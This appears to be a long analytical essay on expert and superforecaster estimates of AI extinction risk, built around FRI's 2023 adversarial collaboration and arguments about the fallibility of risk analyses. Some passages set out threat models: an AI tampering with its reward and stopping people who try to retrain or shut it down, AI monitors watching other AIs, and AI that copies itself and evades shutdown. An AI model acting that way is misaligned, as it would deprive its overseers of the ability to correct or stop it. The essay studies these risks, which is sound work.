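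Keeping AI away from weapons depends on computer security as well as good judgement, because refusing to hand over control would not stop an AI that could take it without permission. One team thought an AI might manipulate people to gain control of important systems, or hack into them. It imagined a military computer virus that learns to override industrial control systems in a test and then, without its makers' knowledge, does the same in the real world.

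### Laws, and AI that people choose not to use

One team's optimists expected regulation and control to develop if and when AI became a risk. A forecaster on another team argued that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws that discourage dangerous research and steer researchers towards safer work. If development depends on a small number of people in a few countries, those countries' governments could do much of the regulating without a global treaty.

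The pessimists didn't think regulation was possible. Some teams worried that companies, countries and individuals would take risks for short-term profit. One suggested that people might dismiss the threat because it sounds strange, or neglect it because they face more immediate dangers, such as car accidents and cancer. The argument about where researchers live also gets weaker as the knowledge spreads, because a law in one country doesn't apply to a laboratory in another.

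The 2023 project gives a rough measure of this disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs. The concerned group gave 4%. Even 20% is far too small to explain the skeptics' low forecast. Since they thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, their medians suggest something like a 70% chance that people would build it and use it widely. Most of their confidence must come from what they expected to happen after wide deployment.

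There is also some evidence that attention to a danger can reassure people who worry about it. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts during the project, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of them cited the increased attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. But attention is only the beginning of a response. A law supports the optimists' case if it covers the systems that could do the most harm, takes effect before they exist, and has penalties heavy enough to deter large companies. A company that voluntarily pauses work on a system shows that developers can stop when they see a problem, but its competitors may continue, and the company decides when to resume.

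### Safety research and AIs that watch other AIs

Several forecasters expected safety research to keep growing because it had become so popular, and to produce breakthroughs that would help people avoid the dangers of advanced AI. Their team also argued that people tend to underestimate defences against a danger that is highly uncertain and has no base rate. One person can come up with a plausible attack, but defences often come from many people solving problems that nobody has yet described.

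Another team replied that safety research had perhaps sped up over the previous two years but still wasn't keeping pace with AI's abilities. It cited a forecasting tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters underestimated progress by 2022 on most of the AI tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point, but it challenges the idea that forecasters underrate defence.

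Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures. One team warned that this might not work with very powerful AI, because people might not get another chance after the first serious failure. This objection is strongest if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. If weaker systems fail in similar ways first, researchers can study those failures while they are still harmless.

Some forecasters hoped that AI systems could keep one another in check. They suggested giving each system a narrow function, building in fail-safes, or using other AGIs to control an AGI's actions. An AI monitor could review everything another AI does faster than any person could, which would help when people approve actions they don't understand. But it would add little protection if both systems had the same flaw, as they might if one company trained them the same way. Some teams saw danger in AIs fighting each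 other for control, since an AI strong enough to restrain another might also be strong enough to harm people.

### AI without ill intent

One team wrote that it was unlikely all AIs would have ill intent, and asked what incentive an AI would have to act against people. The team suggested that people might be like ants to it, occasionally a nuisance but easy to deal with. The best form of this argument is that hostility towards other groups comes from a history of competition for food, territory and status, and an AI has no such history unless its makers give it one. The claim that not *all* AIs would be hostile is much weaker, because one sufficiently powerful hostile AI might be enough to cause extinction.

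An AI expert on another team explained how an AI could cause harm without being hostile to anyone. Developers often train an AI by giving it a reward, or score, for doing what they want. The expert argued that in most plausible situations, the AI would find it easier to tamper with the score than to earn it. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI would know this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them from interfering.

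But each step is open to doubt. The AI has to pursue the score itself rather than the work the score was supposed to measure. It also has to understand how people would react and be strong enough to resist them. An AI that pursued the score but couldn't resist people would probably get caught, which would give its developers an early warning. So this argument for danger is strongest if AI changes quickly from being easy to correct to being impossible to correct.

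### Why one error about pace affects both arguments

Nearly all of these defences take time. Legislators need time to pass laws, researchers to learn from failures, and armed forces to find out what their systems do. Forecasters who expected sudden progress worried that there might not be enough. One team feared that making a model four times larger might unexpectedly produce AGI, with neither companies nor society prepared for it. Others described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research designs a better version of itself, which then does the same. People might not act quickly enough to regain control.

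People's responses to AI can also delay the arrival of dangerous AI. One XPT team listed legislation and a public backlash among the reasons AI development might slow down. A forecaster who treats regulation both as a cause of late arrival and as protection after arrival could be double-counting it.

A forecaster who treats late arrival and effective response as independent safeguards will therefore underestimate the risk. Take someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow, with these invented figures:

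| Pace | Dangerous AI arrives by 2100 | People fail to prevent extinction if it does | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Fast | 90% | 30% | 27% |

If the forecaster considers only slow progress, the answer is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. Including the 10% chance of fast progress gives

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 27% = 3.06%.

Nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from fast progress, which the forecaster considers unlikely. Averaging the two columns separately would hide much of it, because the average chance of arrival (27%) multiplied by the average chance of failure (4.8%) is only 1.3%. Superforecasters may not have made this mistake, since they may already have allowed for fast progress. But a low forecast can depend heavily on being right about pace.

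Fast progress might also help people respond, if they can see it happening. GPT-4 drew policymakers' attention because it was a visible advance. The most important factor is the time between a warning that convinces people and the arrival of an AI they can't stop. Theoretical arguments generally didn't move the skeptics in the 2023 project, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. For instance, the skeptics said their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If a government waited for the same kind of proof and then took ten years to write and enforce effective rules, the demonstration would have to come at least ten years before the danger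 became serious.

The skeptics thought AI could still cause severe harm in the long run. FRI asked both groups about severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Rodriguez remarked in her interview with Karger that people who aren't worried about AI often say safety work or good governance will solve the problem, whereas these skeptics seemed to expect the trouble to come later. If they had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% forecast for existential catastrophe. Part of the difference is due to the milder outcomes that the longer-run question included.

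## The case from slow change and distrust of long arguments

The skeptics in FRI's 2023 project expected AI to become very capable this century, but didn't expect it to displace humans for centuries. Much of their reasoning would apply to a forecast on any subject. They thought the world usually changes slowly, and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

FRI set the project up as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project and test four explanations for the disagreement. The two groups might have misunderstood each other, had different expectations for the years up to 2030, had different expectations for the longer run, or disagreed about matters much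 broader than AI.

### Who took part and what they forecast

FRI chose participants because they disagreed about AI risk. For the skeptic group, it picked 11 XPT participants who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and whose written reasoning stood out. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, it sought 11 people likely to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended candidates, and FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people it chose for this group had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

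Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, also helped choose the concerned group. This gave that side capable advocates, but they may not be typical of AI specialists. The skeptics aren't typical of superforecasters, because FRI left out everyone whose XPT forecast was 1% or higher. Their median forecast of 0.12% therefore doesn't independently confirm the XPT's 0.38%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years without a break, with either annual world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars (about 1% of that year's output) or a population below one million. A collapse that people recovered from after ten thousand years wouldn't count, and neither would a comfortable life under permanent AI control. One concerned participant lowered their forecast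 during the project because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%, close to the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%) but 20,000 times the lowest among the skeptics. Five skeptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. Nobody in the concerned group raised a forecast.

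FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics thought this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, which fits their belief that the last survivors would be hard to kill. But the groups were still 31 percentage points apart on a question that doesn't require AI to kill people in remote places like the Sahara, so the survivor argument can't account for most of their disagreement.

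### Whether they understood each other

After the XPT, Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and hadn't had time to absorb them. The 2023 project allowed much more time. It ran for eight weeks, and the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views.

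At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptical case much as the skeptics did, citing the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real examples, and people's record of controlling dangerous technologies. The skeptics also described most of the concerned case well, including the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

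A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. This omission is important because the claim directly answers the skeptics' point about how many things would have to go wrong. The concerned participants also spent far less time on the project than the skeptics, a median of 31 hours, and three of the 11 were dissatisfied with the other group, compared with one skeptic.

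Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since people can summarise an argument well without grasping why others find it persuasive. But the project makes it hard to argue that superforecasters give low forecasts only because nobody has explained the danger to them.

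The lack of movement is also less surprising when compared with other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects often run new studies together, whereas the participants in FRI's project mostly had arguments and reading, and many already knew the main arguments.

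### How much the next few years could settle

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do by 2030, they could wait and see who was right. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions and asked the participants how likely each event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened.

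It then scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and the answer would make a real difference to their forecast. In one of FRI's examples, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Her forecast will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average out at the one she has now:

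0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

They have to, because if Alice expected to be more worried on average after 2030, she should be more worried already. The score is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall, where the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1 − *p*).

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now and will be 0.2128 on average once she knows the answer to this question. The difference, about 0.0045, is the question's value of information. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173, so this question gives her about 2% of the value of a perfect answer. That is roughly as good as the concerned group's best questions about 2030.

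A question about a terrible event can have no value of information. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code for the project, Eve puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people at 15%. Her forecast would be 3% with or without the attack, so the question scores zero. Some questions that people often argue about also scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

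The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimates had halved. So each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. But this reliance on one another also makes agreement among many superforecasters weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

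### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated which question would bring each pair closest together. For 49 pairs, the best question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The concerned group's median forecast for such a finding was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

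Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find these abilities, Blake's forecast will rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Blake's will hardly change and Yael's will fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

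FRI combined the pair's views into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. FRI's own logarithmic measure of disagreement gives a reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

So the groups' forecasts would converge mainly because the concerned participants became less worried after years without the finding. The skeptics could contribute little to the expected change, because people with very low forecasts don't expect alarming evidence to appear. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since those cases alone would bring their average forecast above 0.1%.

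The best crux also has so little effect for other reasons. Seventy of the 77 years in the forecast come after 2030. FRI scored questions one at a time, so nobody knows what the participants would conclude if several surprising things happened together. The groups also interpreted some events differently. Some concerned participants would be reassured if evaluators found these abilities, since it would show that the tests worked and might persuade governments to act. James, a skeptic, objected that a model might only barely have the abilities and might never harm anyone. A reader of FRI's post on the forum LessWrong thought one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because the largest models run on specialised equipment that would take a team of engineers to set up.

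The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. If the alignment researchers didn't become less worried, the concerned group would become more worried, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts either way. If most people who had thought carefully about a theoretical solution to alignment believed it should work, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2% and the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%. The skeptics' reaction is at least consistent, since they gave as little weight to a reassuring theory as to a frightening one, though a forecast of 0.1% has little room to fall.

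These scores are reliable only if people can predict how they would react. FRI asked the concerned participants to forecast existential catastrophe if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median forecast was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When FRI asked again and gave them about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast if the events hadn't happened. They also tended to expect that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, although three of them had already lowered theirs because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

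### Agreement about the far future

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, and they gave similar chances of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years. The medians in Rosenberg and colleagues' report show that they differed over when that harm would happen.

| When AI first causes severe harm | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
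| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up because each figure is a separate median. The skeptics' 7.6% for this century is more than 60 times their forecast of existential catastrophe. Much of that probably comes from people misusing AI in ways that leave others alive but miserable. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. Many of them considered even their extinction forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

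The two groups disagreed most about extinction caused by AI without human misuse. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For AI causing it unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The skeptics therefore thought unintentional extinction, which even remote survivors couldn't escape, was even less likely than deliberate killing. They must have doubted that an AI would have both the goals and the power to make the planet uninhabitable this century.

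The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, four centuries after the concerned group's, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". In the meantime, some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, like the internet, or to merge gradually with people. Others thought AI might cause a collapse from which humanity would recover. Two thought AI could learn only a limited amount from text, so they would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

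Very fast economic growth wouldn't settle the argument, because the participants disagreed about whether it would be a bad sign. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe, and four said it wouldn't change their forecast. The other eight said it would lower their forecast, in some cases because it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

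### The world usually changes slowly

A sensible version of the slow-change argument is that, although sudden changes happen, someone without special knowledge of the future will usually do better by expecting things to continue roughly as they are. On this view, predictions of rapid upheaval need unusually good evidence. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, and an argument that it will end within a lifetime has to outweigh that record.

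Extinction by 2100 would also require several slow processes to finish in time. James said AI would look much more dangerous to him if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. First people would have to build an AI that far surpassed them, then it would have to turn against them, and then it would need a long time to kill them all. If those stages took 40, 25 and 15 years, starting in 2023, the last would end in 2103. People would also have decades to notice what was happening.

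Inventions take time to spread, too. Ash, another skeptic, argued that if a new technology will be widely available in 2030, people should have been able to buy early versions in 2023. By that test, virtual reality headsets might be common by 2030, but robots that could do human-level tasks would not. Blake added that people underestimate how attached others are to old technology. Some of the concerned group found this persuasive. Quentin said the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

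But slow adoption offers less protection against an AI that doesn't depend on customers. Quentin also suggested that an AI could act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, without waiting for anyone to build robots. Several concerned participants expected AI to speed up AI research. If it did, the past progress of human researchers would be a poor guide to future progress.

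The skeptics' own forecasts limit how far they can take the slow-change argument. They expected powerful AI by 2100, so they accepted that one enormous change would probably happen within a lifetime. The argument can keep their risk forecast near 0.1% only if it still applies after that change, when AI would do most mental work better than people, and there is no record of how fast the world changes under those conditions.

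The argument also depends on the deadline. In the three-stage example, if each stage took a tenth less time, the last would end in 2095 instead of 2103, and extinction would fall within the forecast period. Slowness alone delays the danger without reducing it, which fits what the skeptics said about the next 1,000 years. To give a very low forecast for this century, a forecaster has to be confident that the stages will run well past 2100 or that people will use the extra time well.

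### Why the skeptics distrust long arguments

The skeptics' other general reason was distrust of the kind of argument they were hearing. Blake told a member of the concerned group that theories usually turn out wrong when tested against reality, unless they have a solid mathematical basis. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be very suspicious of them. Stella, who was in the concerned group, gave perhaps the clearest summary of this objection, which is that many arguments for existential risk have several steps, no direct evidence and vague central concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments like that are often wrong.

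Part of the objection is arithmetic. Suppose extinction requires six things to happen, and each has a one-in-three chance even if all the previous ones have happened. The chance of all six is

(1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.14%,

which is close to the skeptics' median. Each step may sound plausible when someone explains it, and a vivid story about all six can make the whole sequence seem likely. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

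The other part is that mistakes in arguments about AI risk are hard to find. Blake quoted a researcher who wrote that in most fields people can check a theory by observation or with a mathematical model, but that neither was available for AI risk. Engineers may discover a mistake in a bridge design when they test the bridge, whereas a mistake in the third step of an argument about superintelligence could go unnoticed for decades while people built further arguments on it.

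A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary developed this point, writing that philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that completely convince their supporters but not other philosophers. In the commenter's view, when a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people whom researchers chose for their forecasting records, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter also thought that the two sides faced different temptations. AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising their forecast from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

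The arithmetic supports the skeptics less if the steps are connected. An AI intelligent enough to escape human control is also more likely to be able to hide its plans, gather resources and defeat anyone who tries to stop it. If the first of the six steps still has a one-in-three chance, but each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 11%. That is roughly 80 times as high as if each step had an independent one-in-three chance. A long chain of steps is a reason for a forecaster to be careful, but the forecast depends on how likely each step is once the previous ones have happened.

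Wesley, from the concerned group, denied that the argument was long. In his version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. This version is easier to follow and harder to dismiss as a chain of speculation. But it may look short because it leaves out how likely the AI is to want people dead and how it would kill them, which are the points the skeptics doubted most.

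Another commenter thought the difference in style might come from the positions people were defending rather than from any special fondness for theory among the concerned participants. Nobody has ever built AGI, a technology that leaves no survivors, or supply chains that run without people. A skeptic can point to that record, while anyone who expects a break from it needs an argument with several steps. The first commenter replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, since a position that is hard to argue for is usually less likely to be true.

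The skeptics' premise also needs evidence. Blake's example of a failed prediction was that the Y2K bug would make computers break down at the start of 2000. But programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand, so the lack of disaster doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. None of the participants had counted how often multi-step arguments about technology turn out to be right, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave it to future research whether people who trust such arguments forecast less accurately. Suspicion of long arguments is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much it should lower a forecast.

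### What happened to less intelligent species

The concerned group also had a historical comparison, the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Some of them concluded that a species is in serious danger once a much more intelligent one appears, and that humanity will be in that position once AI is much more capable than people. This argument doesn't need a long chain of theory, and it relies on how often less intelligent species have died out rather than how often humanity has.

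Blake answered that nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and that many species have lived alongside humans without trouble. The XPT team that mentioned raccoons made a similar argument. Whether people would be more like the cockroaches or the large mammals depends on the AI's goals. People are as widespread as cockroaches, which favours survival, but they also use much of the world's land and energy, and they could try to switch the AI off. Teshi, a concerned participant, thought that an AI much more capable than people would decide what happened to the Earth's surface, much as people do now.

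The comparison fails in one important respect, because mammoths didn't design humans. Developers choose what an AI learns from, test it and can change it before they release it. One skeptic also expected AI to pick up human values from the human data it is trained on. At least one concerned participant learned more during the project about how often other species had died out once humans appeared, found the history less alarming than they had assumed, and lowered their forecast.

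Wesley concluded, more modestly, that because different historical comparisons suggest different starting points, people should at least avoid starting from an extremely confident one. This criticism applies more strongly to a forecast of 0.0001% than to one near 1%. As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives only a 5% chance that the extinction of large mammals is the right comparison, and thinks it implies a 20% risk this century. That possibility alone adds one percentage point to the forecast. A forecaster who wants to stay at 0.12% has to put at least one of those two figures much lower.

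### What survival would require

The concerned participants also used the skeptics' argument about many steps against them, saying that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Researchers would have to find out how to give AI safe goals, companies would have to use the solution even when it slowed them down, and governments would have to stop anyone who refused. Teshi called the skeptics' way of thinking "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Wesley told Blake in a call that things could go many ways and that humans survived in very few of them.

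One safeguard can make up for the failure of another. A company might release an AI with badly chosen goals, for example, and then notice the problem and withdraw it before it became powerful enough to resist. If people get second chances like this, the odds of each step going right matter much less. If five things each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all five do is 59%, but that is the chance of survival only if a single failure means extinction.

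The concerned group's argument is strongest if the skeptics are wrong about slow change and AI becomes dangerous suddenly. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

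## The case for allowing for flawed arguments

The skeptics distrusted long arguments for danger because such arguments often contain unnoticed mistakes. Arguments for safety can contain them too, and these mistakes matter most when the argument supports a probability close to zero. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how to allow for them. Ord later made the 10% estimate for AI.

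"Probing the Improbable" discusses what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its writers can check each step, or offer a second line of reasoning in case one step fails, but no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken, so the reader has to allow for that separately.

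### The formula

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* mean that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of those two cases:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". *P*(*X* | *A*) is the number in the report. *P*(*A*) is the chance that the argument is sound, and *P*(not *A*) is the chance that it is flawed. *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is usually the hardest to estimate. It has to cover harmless flaws as well as serious ones, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

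Ord and his co-authors suppose that the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the total just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report, because an accident as rare as the report estimated would be much less likely.

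Since *P*(*A*) is 1 − *P*(not *A*), the formula can also be written as

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × [*P*(*X* | not *A*) − *P*(*X* | *A*)].

The last part corrects for possible flaws in the argument. A correction of a given size matters much more for a small probability than for a large one. In the paper's comparison, adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

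A flaw could also mean that the danger is smaller than estimated. But a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by almost 100 percentage points. Higher forecasts can fall further. If the concerned group's 20% came from an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total would fall to 18.1%.

### Flaws in theory, model and calculation

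An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory is the background knowledge, such as Newton's laws or the accepted assumptions of a field. The model applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations derive a number from the model. The theory and model don't have to be exactly right, only accurate enough for the question. Newton's laws are accurate enough to predict an asteroid's path but not to describe electrons in an atom.

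If *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is adequate and *C* that the calculations are correct, then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M* | *T*) × *P*(*C*).

The chance that the model is right depends on the theory, because it is hard to build a good model from a bad theory. An arithmetic mistake is equally likely whether the theory is good or bad. If the theory, the model given that theory, and the calculation each had a 99% chance of being right, the argument would have about a 97% chance of being sound.

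Ord and colleagues give a historical example of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

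Parameter uncertainty is the narrower problem of not knowing the right value for an input, such as the asteroid's mass. An analyst can deal with it by trying a range of values, but trying different masses won't reveal that the model left out another planet's gravity. Comparing several models helps more, but an analyst can only compare models that somebody has thought of.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses a statistical model to study uncertainty about AI risk and concludes that this uncertainty pulls the overall distribution towards low risk. Bates is confident of this "given certain structural assumptions about AI Risk", but varying the model's inputs can't show whether those assumptions are right. The skeptics' argument about many steps has the same limitation. Changing each step's chance from one in three to one in four addresses parameter uncertainty, but it can't reveal a flaw in the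 model, such as an overlooked connection between the steps.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors used retractions to show that flawed arguments are common. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Many seriously flawed papers also escape retraction.

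People make mistakes in simple arithmetic surprisingly often. Studies of hospitals suggested that staff made dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives were at stake. Ord and his co-authors thought risk analysts were probably more careful, and suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. Other researchers had found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

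Most of these errors probably didn't matter much. The errors in the two journals were mostly rounding or copying mistakes, which rarely overturn a paper's conclusion, so 11% is too high an estimate of how often such arguments fail. The evidence also dates from 2008 or earlier, and much of it comes from medicine. It makes it plausible that at least one in 1,000 arguments is flawed, which is enough to undermine a stated risk of one in a billion. But it can't establish the flaw rate for a forecast about AI. The record of forecasters and their arguments is more relevant to that.

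### The collider case

Ord and his co-authors tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter. Others worried about a change in the vacuum of space that would spread at the speed of light. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions, many of them more energetic, for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

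A 1999 analysis used cosmic rays to estimate the danger of strange matter from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. It put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The argument had a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common and they had just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the analysis and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion still held. The episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an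 important safety argument, but it is also a reason not to assume that a flaw means disaster is likely.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, would not endanger the Earth. Established theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays produce, so its survival would be evidence of safety. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the ones before it fail, so the whole case is much stronger than any one of them.

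Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The paper objects that a number so small isn't robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater.

Ord and his co-authors instead asked how small the risk from a flawed argument would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, *P*(not *A*) × *P*(*X* | not *A*) would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume a chance that low without further argument. They claimed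 only that the safety report should not be the final word, not that the LHC was likely to destroy the Earth.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes the same point with an election. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and nobody knows anything else about the race. That figure is the confidence inside the model. Someone outside the model should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because there is a greater than one in a billion chance that a programmer made a serious mistake or a staff member swapped the candidates' chances when publishing them.

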